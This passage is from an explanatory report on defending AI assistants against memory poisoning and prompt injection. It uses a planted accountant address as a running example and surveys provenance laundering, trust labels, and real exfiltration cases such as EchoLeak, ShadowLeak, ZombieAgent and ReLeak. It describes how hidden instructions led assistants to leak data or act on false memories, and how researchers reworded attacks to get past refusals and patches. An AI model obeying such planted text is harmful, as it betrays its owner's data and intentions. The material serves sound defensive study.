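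Karunanidhi therefore calls the larger weight an exclusion filter. This slightly overstates its effect on the planted memories, which still filled 8.8% of the retrieved text, or about 1.3 places per question. They were retrieved because they closely resembled the questions. Honest untrusted text is retrieved less often because nobody has written it to match a query.

In that experiment, every untrusted memory was also false, so the trust level alone could identify false memories. Karunanidhi ran two further tests to separate trust level from falsity. In one, 18.7% of the corpus was harmless text labelled untrusted and another 1.18% was false memories, so about 94% of the untrusted text was harmless. The larger weight still raised accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000, so the defence didn't depend on the label identifying false text. But 0.7000 is a best case, because none of the harmless untrusted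 memories contained an answer to a question, and excluding them removed distractions without losing any answers.

The other test had no false memories. Karunanidhi labelled the memories that contained the answers as untrusted and everything else as internal. Accuracy fell from 0.8583 without a weight for trust to 0.0417 (5 questions out of 120) with the larger weight, at which the search never retrieved a memory that contained the answer. In 96.2% of cases the assistant said it couldn't answer, which is at least safer than giving a false answer. An attack success rate would not reflect this drop in accuracy, because there was no attack.

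Real stores lie between these two extremes. If a tenth of the owner's questions depend on untrusted notes, the assistant would fail on roughly that tenth with the larger weight. The share could be much higher for someone who clips bookings, invoices and clients' messages. The larger weight would protect the owner from the stranger's address, but it might also keep the assistant from telling them when a flight leaves.

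Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the weight is usable, but measured only two settings with one embedding model. The arithmetic more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that weighting by channel helps only when a trusted note contains the answer. Two notes from the same channel lose the same number of points, so no weight can rank an honest untrusted note above a false one from that channel that matches the query better.

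### Reserving places for each kind of source

As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many untrusted notes can be retrieved for a query. Of 15 places, for example, 13 could be reserved for trusted notes and 2 for untrusted ones. A false note could not then push out all the trusted evidence, however well it matched the query, and untrusted notes would always have some room.

Karunanidhi has not built or tested this limit. It would have to be below three, because the false memories in the main experiment filled only three places. False memories could also fill every place open to untrusted notes and keep out a legitimate one. Even with a limit of one, the model would still have to choose between the stranger's address and the old one.

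The limit would also work only if each note kept the right label. If the assistant summarised the stranger's email and the software saved the summary as the assistant's own note, the false address would take one of the trusted places.

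## How a note loses the record of where it came from

Provenance is the record of where a piece of text came from and how it reached the store. For the clipped message about the accountant's new address, a full record would include the sender, the channel (email), the date, and the fact that the owner clipped it. Software can use that record to rank notes, or to reserve places for trusted ones, only while the record stays attached to the address, and ordinary use of the store often separates them.

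### What provenance doesn't show

A correct provenance label doesn't show whether a note is true. Karunanidhi stresses that an untrusted memory in Aegis may be accurate and an internal one may be wrong. This limits the label as a defence, but it also makes it possible for software to assign one, since software can record that a message came by email without knowing whether the message is true. Aegis also stops a program from giving a memory a higher trust level than the program itself has, though it can choose a lower one.

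A note's folder shows only where someone put it. If the owner files the stranger's message under "Accountant", beside real letters from the accountant, the message will seem to come from the accountant too. The name of a note's author can mislead in the same way. *ClawMMU* (2026), a proposed memory system for assistants, therefore records both who produced a piece of memory and which earlier pieces went into it. If the assistant summarized the stranger's email, the system would record the assistant as the producer and the email as the origin.

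A digital signature is a code computed from a text and a secret key. It shows that someone with the key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. Sharma's signatures failed against false notes that came in by the normal route, and Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, found the same with a different kind of false note. Their attacker controlled a plug-in that had permission to write to the assistant's memory, and used it to add notes stating that a safety step, such as checking a source, was already complete, so that the assistant would skip it. These notes had valid signatures because an authorised program wrote them. With signature checks in place, reworded notes of this kind succeeded in 99% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% on Llama 3.1 8B, almost exactly the rates without any defence.

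Rahman and Kim propose checking such notes against a separate log of the steps the software has carried out. Only the code that performs the steps can write to the log, and the assistant may skip a step only if the log contains it. No attack succeeded against this check. But the log covers only events the software can observe, so it couldn't confirm a note reading "The owner checked this address by phone."

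### Three ways to launder the accountant message

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes provenance loss, in which information about the source disappears, from laundering, in which the changed text then appears more trustworthy than its origin warrants. A missing source label does little harm if the software treats unlabelled notes as untrusted, but many systems treat them as trusted.

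Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three laundering routes, and the accountant message could take any of them.

The assistant might summarise the message while condensing the month's business notes into a page of its own. The stranger wrote, "I've changed my email address, so please send invoices to the new one." The assistant writes, "The accountant's email address has changed," and gives the new one. Because the summary omits the sender, a stranger's claim now reads as fact. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a summary can also remove any suspicious wording while keeping the part that later triggers an action.

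A trusted tool might also repeat the address. The assistant passes the message to the owner's contacts program, which extracts the address and returns it in a contact card. If the assistant saves the card with the contacts program as its source, the address appears to come from the owner's address book.

The stranger could also send three messages, each posing as a different person: the accountant, a colleague at the same firm and the firm's office manager. Even if all three notes keep their correct labels, they seem to confirm each other.

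| What happened | What a reader of the store sees | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The owner clipped the message | An email announcing a new address | Whether the accountant sent it |
| The assistant summarised it | A note by the assistant giving the accountant's address | That the address came from an email |
| A trusted tool repeated it | A contact card from the contacts program | That the email supplied the address |
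| The stranger sent three versions | Three emails that agree, and one older note that doesn't | That one person wrote all three |

Ordinary code sometimes loses the source before a model summarises anything. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examined nine open-source coding assistants that summarise a conversation when it grows too long and then discard the original. Five of them first turned the conversation into one block of plain text, in which only written labels showed who had said what. Text from a file or web page could imitate those labels, and in 87 to 100% of tests the summary presented it as the user's own words. The other four kept the speaker in a separate field, and the rate was 0%. Their summaries often included the planted text too, but attributed it to a document.

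Dabirsiaghi also tested a fix for programs that flatten the conversation. Ordinary code compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the messages the user wrote. This check caught 77% of the laundered text and wrongly demoted 2% of the genuine content.

### Authority collapse without an attacker

Memory systems also lose sources when nobody is attacking them. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this "authority collapse", meaning that the saved memory implies more authority than its source had. Their benchmark for it, AuthMem-Bench, published in August, uses pairs of conversations that differ only in who makes a claim.

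Zhan and colleagues made 350 pairs of conversations by combining 50 customer-service conversations with seven kinds of change in the source of a fact. In one pair, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the user says their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user doesn't mention a city, but the tool that looks up the policy also returns a third party's report that the user lives in Asterhaven. A memory system might save "The user's home city is Asterhaven" from both. A later task requires the home city, and the assistant should take it from memory only if the user supplied it.

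They then tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven language models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining one saved none of the 350 unauthorised claims, so it could not lose their sources. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 17.8% as if established, and saved 8.2% with the limits of their source intact.

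The omissions hid much of the problem. When the researchers told the models to save the claim, 55.8% of the claims lost their source. When they also told the models to keep who made the claim and any uncertainty, this fell to 9.9%.

To measure the effect on later actions, they gave the assistant the saved claim directly, in several forms:

| What the assistant received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
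|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in words and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the assistants acted on it about equally often whether or not they should have. Describing the source in the sentence helped surprisingly little, but a separate label made a large difference.

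Those labels were correct because the researchers supplied them. In a test of the whole process, a model worked out which message each memory came from, and a fixed rule turned the speaker into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while completed authorised actions went from 139 to 140. The model gave only 0.6% of memories a dangerously high label, but the conversations contained no text designed to mislead it about sources, and an attacker would have a reason to write such text.

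### Louck's definition and three theorems

Louck's paper, from June 2026, asks which defences an attacker can defeat by laundering. It ranks authority in three levels, with untrusted text at the bottom, the assistant's own notes in the middle, and trusted sources at the top. A defence *D* gives each memory *x* one of these levels. Let *τ* stand for any series of summaries, tool repetitions and planted copies. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *τ*,

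*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

In other words, the attacker can raise a memory's authority without the consent of the user or a trusted source. The defence is non-malleable if *D*(*τ*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*) for every memory *x* and every such series *τ*.

A detector would be malleable if it rated the accountant message as more trustworthy after the assistant reworded it. A lineage system, which records links between notes and the notes they came from, would also be malleable if the summary broke the link and the software trusted notes without one.

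The security goal is that no untrusted memory causes a consequential action, such as a payment or the sending of private data, unless its authority has risen in an approved way. In plain words, the three theorems are:

1. A defence that decides from a memory's content, or from links inferred from that content, is malleable, and an attacker can use this to cause a forbidden action. The counterexample has three steps: save the untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
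2. If the software doesn't fix a memory's origin when saving it, a forbidden action is possible.
3. If the software ties authority to the recorded origin and raises it only in the approved ways, laundering can't cause a forbidden action.

Louck established these theorems with a model checker, a program that works through every state a small model of a system can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and the third theorem held in all 3,270 reachable states. For larger memories, Louck used the checker to show that no single step can break the security property, and argued by hand that this doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions. A complete machine-checked proof covering all memory sizes doesn't exist yet.

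Like Sharma's theorem, the first one is worded too broadly, because it also covers a defence that blocks every action.

### How trust passes on and how it can rise

Louck's central rule is that derived text inherits the lowest trust of its sources:

trust(derived text) = min(trust of each source)

A summary of nine notes by the owner and one email from a stranger is therefore as untrusted as the email. *ClawMMU* and *SPA* (2026), another proposed defence, use the same principle. In *ClawMMU* it also helps with cleanup, because if the owner learns that the email was fraudulent and revokes it, everything derived from it becomes invalid too.

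For tools, Louck applies the rule to whatever the assistant passes into a call. The contact card would be untrusted because the contacts program made it from an untrusted email. But the rule as described seems to leave a gap when data is stored and retrieved later. If the assistant stores the new address in the contacts program today and looks it up next month, the only input to the later call is the word "accountant". That word came from the owner, so the result could count as trusted. *Kairos* (2026) addresses this kind of gap by making any place the assistant writes to inherit the labels of everything the assistant had read before writing.

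A memory's authority can rise only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question or the user approves the exact action. Louck counts sources as independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data, as with a company's own register and a bank. The stranger's three emails don't count as confirmation because none of them is trusted. In a test with three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three confirmations stopped the second attacker as well.

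The user's approval is valid once, for a particular tool, recipient, amount and time. If the recipient's address changes after the user approves an email, the approval is void.

A self-employed person is unlikely to have two independent trusted sources for an accountant's email address, so in practice the owner would have to decide. An owner who believes the stranger's message will approve the email. The approval request therefore needs to show that the address came from an outside message, which the software can do only if it has kept a record of its source.

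### Results over eight models

Louck compared this defence, called TMA-NM, with three earlier types of defence on eight models, most released in 2025. "Direct attack" means the untrusted text reached the assistant without laundering, and the laundering column averages the results for the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
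|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Permissions within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Scoring the content stopped the direct attack completely but was no better than having no defense once the text had been laundered. Tracking lineage resisted the planted copies but failed against summaries and text repeated by tools. A stricter version, which refused any note with an unclear history, stopped the summaries but still let through 74% of the attacks that used a trusted tool. It also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

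With TMA-NM, each laundering route had no successes in 192 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%. But the zero follows almost directly from the rule, because in the main test the software had a correct record of every memory's origin, and ordinary code blocked any action a model proposed based on an untrusted memory. Undefended models acted on laundered text about two-thirds of the time, which is a more informative result.

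The comparison with earlier defences also depends on how Louck rebuilt them. The session-permissions version assumed that saved memory was clean, so it was bound to fail. Louck tested content scoring more fairly in a separate experiment on three models, varying the score at which a language-model judge blocked an action. A setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of laundered attacks, and the only setting that stopped all the attacks also blocked every legitimate action.

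The table's last column counts only legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. When a legitimate action was based only on an untrusted source, TMA-NM always asked the user instead of carrying it out automatically. Louck didn't measure how often that would happen in real use, but it could be often for someone whose work arrives mostly by email.

A smaller test used Mem0, which rewrites what it saves. The attack succeeded in half of 96 trials without a defence and never succeeded with TMA-NM. The labels survived because TMA-NM kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

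### The label has to be right at the start

All of Louck's guarantees assume that the software labels each memory correctly when it first arrives. The software must base the label on the channel the memory came through, and that channel must be what it appears to be.

The accountant message fits this assumption poorly because the owner clipped it. If the notes program treats everything the owner saves as the owner's own writing, the stranger's address starts with the highest level of trust, and TMA-NM would let the assistant use it without asking. To avoid this, the software would have to distinguish notes the owner typed from notes the owner clipped or pasted.

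The address can also lose its record of origin when the owner retypes it. Louck's defence covers the assistant's actions but not its answers, so the assistant may still tell the owner that the accountant has a new address, ideally with its source. If the owner then types "Send the invoices to the new address" and includes the address, it now comes from the owner, and the software has no basis for stopping the email.

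Correct labels on individual messages don't protect the conversation as a whole. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that a defence based on origin alone can accept a user's messages after some have gone missing or changed order. If the owner writes "Send the invoices" and then "Wait until I've called him," a summary containing only the first message is correctly labelled but misstates what the owner wants.

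### Storing a claim as a claim

Software can also keep the source in the memory itself, by saving "An email states that the accountant's address has changed" instead of "The accountant's address has changed." *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared memory designs on invented users with months of chat and email. One design stored facts as a network of linked entries and could store anything a third party had written only as a claim linked to the person who made it.

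Spencer planted false claims in incoming emails and later asked 14 questions about them, three times each. With the claim-based design, the assistant never asserted a planted claim as fact in the 42 trials. Two designs that rewrote everything as plain statements each failed on 2 of the 14 questions. The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, and even with no failures on 14 questions, the claim-based design's true failure rate could be as high as about 19%. The planted emails also weren't written to defeat the claim-based design.

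The complete, unsummarised history did equally well, with no failures in 42 trials. Spencer concludes that preserving the boundary between sources is what matters, and that a network of entries is only one way to do it. Adding the word "unconfirmed" to a plain statement didn't stop the assistant from asserting it.

One false claim did get through in the wider tests, in a record of events. The assistant had correctly saved that the user received a renewal notice for $890, and later repeated the notice's content. Caution about sources also has a drawback. Before the comparison, Spencer checked whether a model with the full history could answer 220 generated questions. It failed on five because it declined to assert facts that appeared only in someone else's email.

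These results look better than the 40.5% that Zhan and colleagues found when the source appeared in words, but Spencer tested answers, while Zhan and colleagues tested actions. An assistant can report a claim along with its source, but to send an email it has to choose an address. Storing claims as claims would probably help more when an owner asks for the accountant's address than when the owner asks the assistant to send the invoices.

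### When almost everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to inherited distrust is that it only spreads, so the label would soon hardly distinguish one summary from another. Suppose a fifth of the owner's notes came from outside, and the assistant writes a summary from ten notes chosen at random. The chance that none of the ten came from outside is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 89% of such summaries would be untrusted. A summary of five of these summaries draws on 50 notes, and its chance of staying trusted is about 1 in 70,000.

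Zhan and colleagues measured a version of this by giving every memory the lowest label of any source in the whole conversation. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones, because the assistant had practically stopped acting.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this spread "label creep" and simulates it in teams of assistants that share work. The labels in the simulation marked sensitive data, but labels marking untrusted data spread in the same way. Using more assistants reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive steps to only a few of them. A single owner could do something similar by summarising outside mail separately from personal notes. But labels still accumulated even when information travelled only between assistants that needed it, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems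 also need a safe way to remove labels.

In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, finer labels that recorded the source of each claim stopped most unauthorised actions without this loss. But it is hard to know which source a claim came from after a model has combined ten notes into a paragraph. *Kairos* calls tracking individual values through a language model an open problem, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that systems which pass labels through every operation commonly mark too much. An owner can therefore choose a safe but blunt rule, or a more selective one that relies on a model's judgement about sources.

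The harm also depends on what an untrusted label prevents. If it blocks every action in any session that has touched outside text, label creep severely limits the assistant. Louck's rule is narrower. The assistant can still read and quote untrusted notes, and the software checks only the value that matters for the action, such as the recipient's address. An untrusted summary of the month's business wouldn't stop the assistant from sending an email to an address the owner had typed.

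The remaining cases need someone to raise the trust label deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an established method called endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. After phoning the accountant on the old number, the owner could endorse the new address for sending invoices, while the rest of the email stayed untrusted. If the owner endorsed it without phoning, the stranger's address would count as trusted, just as a real one would.

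## Why security tools miss what an assistant does with its owner's permissions

Suppose the assistant has now sent the March invoices to the stranger. The owner's mail provider has a complete record of the email, which left the owner's account with the attachments the owner had asked for. The assistant sent it after a valid login, so there was no break-in for a technician to find.

The assistant was a confused deputy, and computer security has known about such programs since the 1970s.

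### A compiler with two masters

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, dates the accident to 1977.

The company Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the files there. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

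According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler acted for both the company and the user. It was supposed to use the company's permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it could not specify which permission to use. The operating system received only the program and file names.

None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler couldn't refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Refusing writes to the billing file by name would have protected only that file. Hardy's written rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". The company then let the compiler specify which of its two permissions it was using, but some programs needed more than two.

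Hardy preferred a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, so knowing its name would not help. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks.

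In the accountant case, the stranger plays the same role as the user who knew the file's name. The stranger couldn't send mail from the owner's account but supplied an address, and the assistant used the owner's permission to send the invoices there.

The assistant is a harder case than the compiler in one respect. The compiler's code kept the two file names apart and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which was which. A language model may not reliably track whether an address came from the owner or the stranger. If it often got this wrong, letting it declare whose authority it was using wouldn't help much.

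A capability could still work if the owner supplied it. The owner would pick the accountant from their address book, and the software would give the assistant a reference to that contact, which it could use as a recipient but not alter. The assistant could not send anything to the stranger's address, because that address would be only text. However, the owner would have to choose the recipient, which is part of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

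### Authentication, authorisation and intention

Authentication establishes who is making a request. When the owner connected the assistant to the mailbox, the mail provider issued it a digital token, which the assistant presents with each request. Authorisation establishes whether that identity may perform the action. Intention is what the owner wanted done, and why.

Conventional security tools mostly test authentication and authorisation. An authorisation rule is in effect a function:

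permit(*s*, *o*, *r*) = 1 or 0

Here *s* is whoever is acting, *o* is the operation and *r* is the thing it affects. For the misdirected email, *s* is the assistant, *o* is sending mail and *r* is the stranger's address. The result is 1, because the owner never restricted whom the assistant could write to. A stricter rule could refuse unfamiliar addresses. But the function's inputs don't include the text that led the assistant to choose *r*, so it can't allow an address when the owner supplied it and refuse the same address when a stranger did.

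This omission mattered less when people performed their own actions. If the owner logs in and sends an email, the login is fairly good evidence that they meant to send it, unless someone has deceived them. With an assistant, the login shows only that the owner connected the mailbox, perhaps months ago. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the designers of company permissions assumed that enough friction would put off a curious employee, but agents don't get tired or frustrated.

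### One email through six controls

A company might have all six controls in the table below. A self-employed person probably has a mail filter and whatever logs their providers keep. The table covers an assistant that runs on its provider's servers and sends email through the owner's mailbox. It describes how these controls usually work and isn't based on a test.

| Control | What it records | Why the record looks normal |
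|---|---|---|
| Mail filter, which screens incoming messages | The clipped message's sender, domain, links and attachments | A short, polite text from an address with no bad history, with nothing to open |
| Data-loss prevention, which looks for confidential material on its way out | An email with invoices attached | The owner sends invoices to outsiders all the time |
| Endpoint monitoring, which watches programs on the owner's computer | A browser in use | No unfamiliar program runs and no file changes |
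| Network proxy, which relays and inspects web traffic | A connection to the assistant's provider | Every request to the assistant produces the same connection |
| Access log, which lists logins and the use of permissions | The assistant's valid token and its permission to send mail | The owner granted both |
| Application audit log, which lists actions inside a program | A search of the notes, then an email, with the time and recipient | The owner's request called for a search and an email |

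Combining the six records wouldn't help much. The audit log may show that the assistant read the clipped message shortly before it sent the email, but the assistant reads something before nearly every email. An ordinary audit log doesn't show the useful fact, which is that the recipient's address came only from the clipped message.

A control can also fail to cover the assistant at all. People Matters reports that Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised emails marked confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite data-protection policies. Microsoft says it has fixed this.

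### A phishing email with two targets

The first tool in the table is the mail filter, and a real phishing email shows how a message can get past one. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing campaign, which Infosecurity Magazine summarised. The sample email looked like internal correspondence. It had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, a trusted spam score, and a public-sector sending domain. These features helped it pass filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

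One email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message. Barracuda describes such attachments as a blind spot for traditional email security. The email also carried hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary, and the person might then go back and open it.

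In an attack like this, the assistant may only write the summary the user asked for, so a log of its actions would contain nothing else. The user then takes the dangerous step with their own login. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a fake priority task to the summary. The task is to change a supplier's payment details. This closely resembles the accountant attack, except that a person makes the payment.

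Barracuda didn't report how widespread the campaign was or how often assistants followed the hidden text, so the sample shows only that somebody is trying this.

### What crosses the owner's network

When the owner types "Send the March invoices to my accountant" into a web page, their computer sends the sentence over an encrypted connection to the provider's servers, which run the model. If the notes and the mailbox are also online, those servers search the notes and send the email through the mail company. That traffic travels between data centres, so the owner's network carries only the request and the later confirmation that the invoices were sent.

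A network proxy therefore has no copy of the email to inspect, even if it can decrypt all the owner's web traffic. Software on the owner's computer has no copy either. The mail company and the assistant's provider have the relevant records, but the owner can see only the parts they make available.

When an assistant runs on the owner's computer, its tool calls start there, so local software can record them. The record would still look ordinary, because the assistant would contact the same mail server as on any other day.

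Attacks that leak data through an image, like Bargury's on ChatGPT, fall between these cases because the user's browser requests the image over the user's network. In the best-known case, the request went to an address that nobody had a reason to block.

### EchoLeak: a leak through the browser

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that Ravia's team at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail, files and chats. An outsider sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, and put private data into the address of an image. The browser sent the data out when it loaded the image. Researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to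 open the email or click on anything.

The email got through Microsoft's prompt-injection classifiers because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Another safeguard let the browser load images only from approved domains, but the image request went to a Microsoft Teams address, which was on the approved list and forwarded the request to the attacker.

A company that logged its web traffic would have had a record of that request, but in an office that uses Teams, it would have been one of many to the same service. Copilot normally cites its sources, and the attackers could suppress that too. Ravia believes no setting available to an administrator would have prevented the attack.

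Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends several further changes, including access rules based on where a text came from and a stricter list of domains.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: leaks from the provider's servers

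Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The victim had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions led the agent to take an employee's name and home address from another email and send them to the attacker. The agent sent them with its own browsing tool, so the attack needed no image and no browser on the victim's side.

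OpenAI's servers sent out the data, so a company's web gateway, endpoint monitoring and browser policies had nothing to intercept. The victim saw nothing unusual on the screen. The only evidence the victim could have found was probably the email itself, and its instructions could be in tiny or white text.

The agent refused the researchers' first, direct attempts, and they needed several rounds of revision before the attack worked every time in repeated tests. They reported the vulnerability in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them and acknowledged it in September. Radware doesn't describe the fix.

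OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it couldn't add private data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (January 2026) reports a way around this restriction that used only unaltered addresses from the attacker's email. The restriction didn't check whether an address belonged to a stranger.

ZombieAgent could also persist after the victim shared a single malicious file with ChatGPT. The assistant saved the attacker's rules in its memory and followed them before answering each later message. OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from using memory and connected services in the same chat, but had blocked using them in only one order. Checking the saved memories was probably the victim's best chance of noticing the attack.

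In another demonstration, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No data left the account, so a tool that looks for leaks would have found nothing.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that ChatGPT's agent may now open links from emails only in limited circumstances (*Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*).

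### Later cases from 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began with a link instead of a stored text. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com page, so tools that block suspicious links let it through. The link also contained instructions, which Copilot carried out as soon as the victim clicked. Copilot then put data from the victim's mailbox into an image request to Bing, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's. Microsoft's safeguard neutralised such images only after the browser had requested them.

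This attack left more evidence than EchoLeak did. A security team could have searched its logs for Copilot links with unusually long, encoded queries, and the victim might have noticed Copilot starting a search they hadn't requested. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. In August, Varonis published a similar one-click attack on the personal version of Copilot. Varonis said this second attack produced "zero anomalous signals", according to *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* (Blake, 2026).

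The team that had found EchoLeak returned to Copilot in December 2026, by then under the name Cato AI Labs. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents three new zero-click attacks, each of which began with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the channels and the dates of the patches:

| Channel | What a defender might have noticed | Patched |
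|---|---|---|
| An image request that Bing passed on | A browser request to Bing | 15 November |
| A link in a document that Copilot created, which Microsoft's own background systems opened | A new file in the user's storage | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran in an isolated area on Microsoft's servers | Probably nothing | 17 September |

The middle column is inferred from how each channel worked. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the background systems could send the data after the chat had ended, and that Microsoft's documentation described the isolated area as blocked from the outside network. Copilot refused direct commands but could mistake the attackers' instructions for legitimate requests, much as in EchoLeak a year and a half earlier.

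All these cases were demonstrations by researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, which is somewhat reassuring, but a victim whose logs looked normal would have had nothing to report. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is better evidence because Microsoft has records that its customers don't.

### Comparing each action with the request

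Radware recommends monitoring an agent's actions and checking that they remain consistent with the user's goals. For example, a second model can compare each proposed tool call with the user's request before the software carries it out. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox and the assistant proposes to email a file to someone, the call doesn't fit the request, regardless of how the attacker worded the message that caused it.

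Monitoring an assistant's actions has an advantage over scanning content. An attacker can word a malicious note in endless ways but must get the assistant to act, and many harmful actions would look out of place.

But some harmful actions fit the user's request well. In Radware's example, the user asked Deep Research to check every source that could supply information about a new employee's process. The attacker had presented a page as an employee lookup service, so opening it seemed to be part of the task.

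In the accountant attack, the owner asks the assistant to send the March invoices to the accountant, and the proposed call sends them to an address that the notes give as the accountant's. The attacker has changed only the address, so a second model that compares the request with the call will find that they agree. If the second model also has the notes, it has the same conflicting addresses to work from as the assistant.

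Radware, which sells a product for protecting AI agents, gives no figures for the accuracy of such monitoring. The behaviour-based detector that flagged 24.7% of harmless email sessions would give an owner with five such sessions a day about 450 false alarms a year (5 × 365 × 0.247). It looked for a pattern of actions without comparing them with the owner's request, so a detector that made this comparison might do better.

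The check must also finish before the action starts. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs sent a malicious email to Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. Manus had recognised their earlier attempts and stopped, but when they disguised the instructions more thoroughly, it ran their code before warning the owner. The flaw has since been patched.

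### Recording which text came before an action

An ordinary audit log would record the time, account, action and recipient of the misdirected email. To explain why the email was sent, an investigator would also need the owner's request, a list of every text in the model's context at that moment, and the channel through which each text arrived.

With those records, ordinary code could search the listed texts for the recipient's address. In the accountant case, the address appears in the clipped email but not in the owner's request or in any earlier correspondence. The software could hold the outgoing email and show the owner where the address came from, without having to judge whether the clipped email sounded malicious.

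This search works well for addresses and account numbers because the assistant has to copy them exactly. It is much weaker for decisions. If an assistant deletes a file after reading ten notes, the log shows that all ten were in the context, but not which of them led to the deletion. The search would also lead to the wrong source if the assistant had already saved the stranger's address in the owner's contacts.

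David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He adds that failed tool calls deserve attention because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. But anyone can open an account with the same assistant and practise there, and those failures would never appear in the victim's log.

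Such a log is a privacy risk because it contains copies of private notes and mail. The software could store a reference to each note instead of its text, but if someone later changes or deletes the note, the reference no longer leads to what the assistant read. If the assistant runs on a provider's servers, only the provider can keep a full record of the context, so the owner depends on what the provider chooses to log and display.

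### Asking the owner to approve

Asking the owner is the most direct way to find out what they want. Before sending the invoices, the software could show the owner the recipient, the attachments and the source of the address, then wait for a click.

An approval request protects the owner only against actions that trigger it. The victims of ReLeak never had to approve anything. In EchoLeak, the data left when a browser loaded an image, which most software would treat as part of displaying the reply rather than as an action by the assistant. Asking the owner to approve every email would not have stopped either attack.

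The owner also has to read the request. If nearly every request is harmless, approving becomes a habit, and a malicious one gets the same quick click as the rest. Security specialists call this approval fatigue. Let *a* be the share of requests that the owner reads properly, and *d* the chance that they recognise a malicious request when they do read it. If the owner rejects only the requests they recognise as malicious, the share of attacks that approval stops is:

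*a* × *d*

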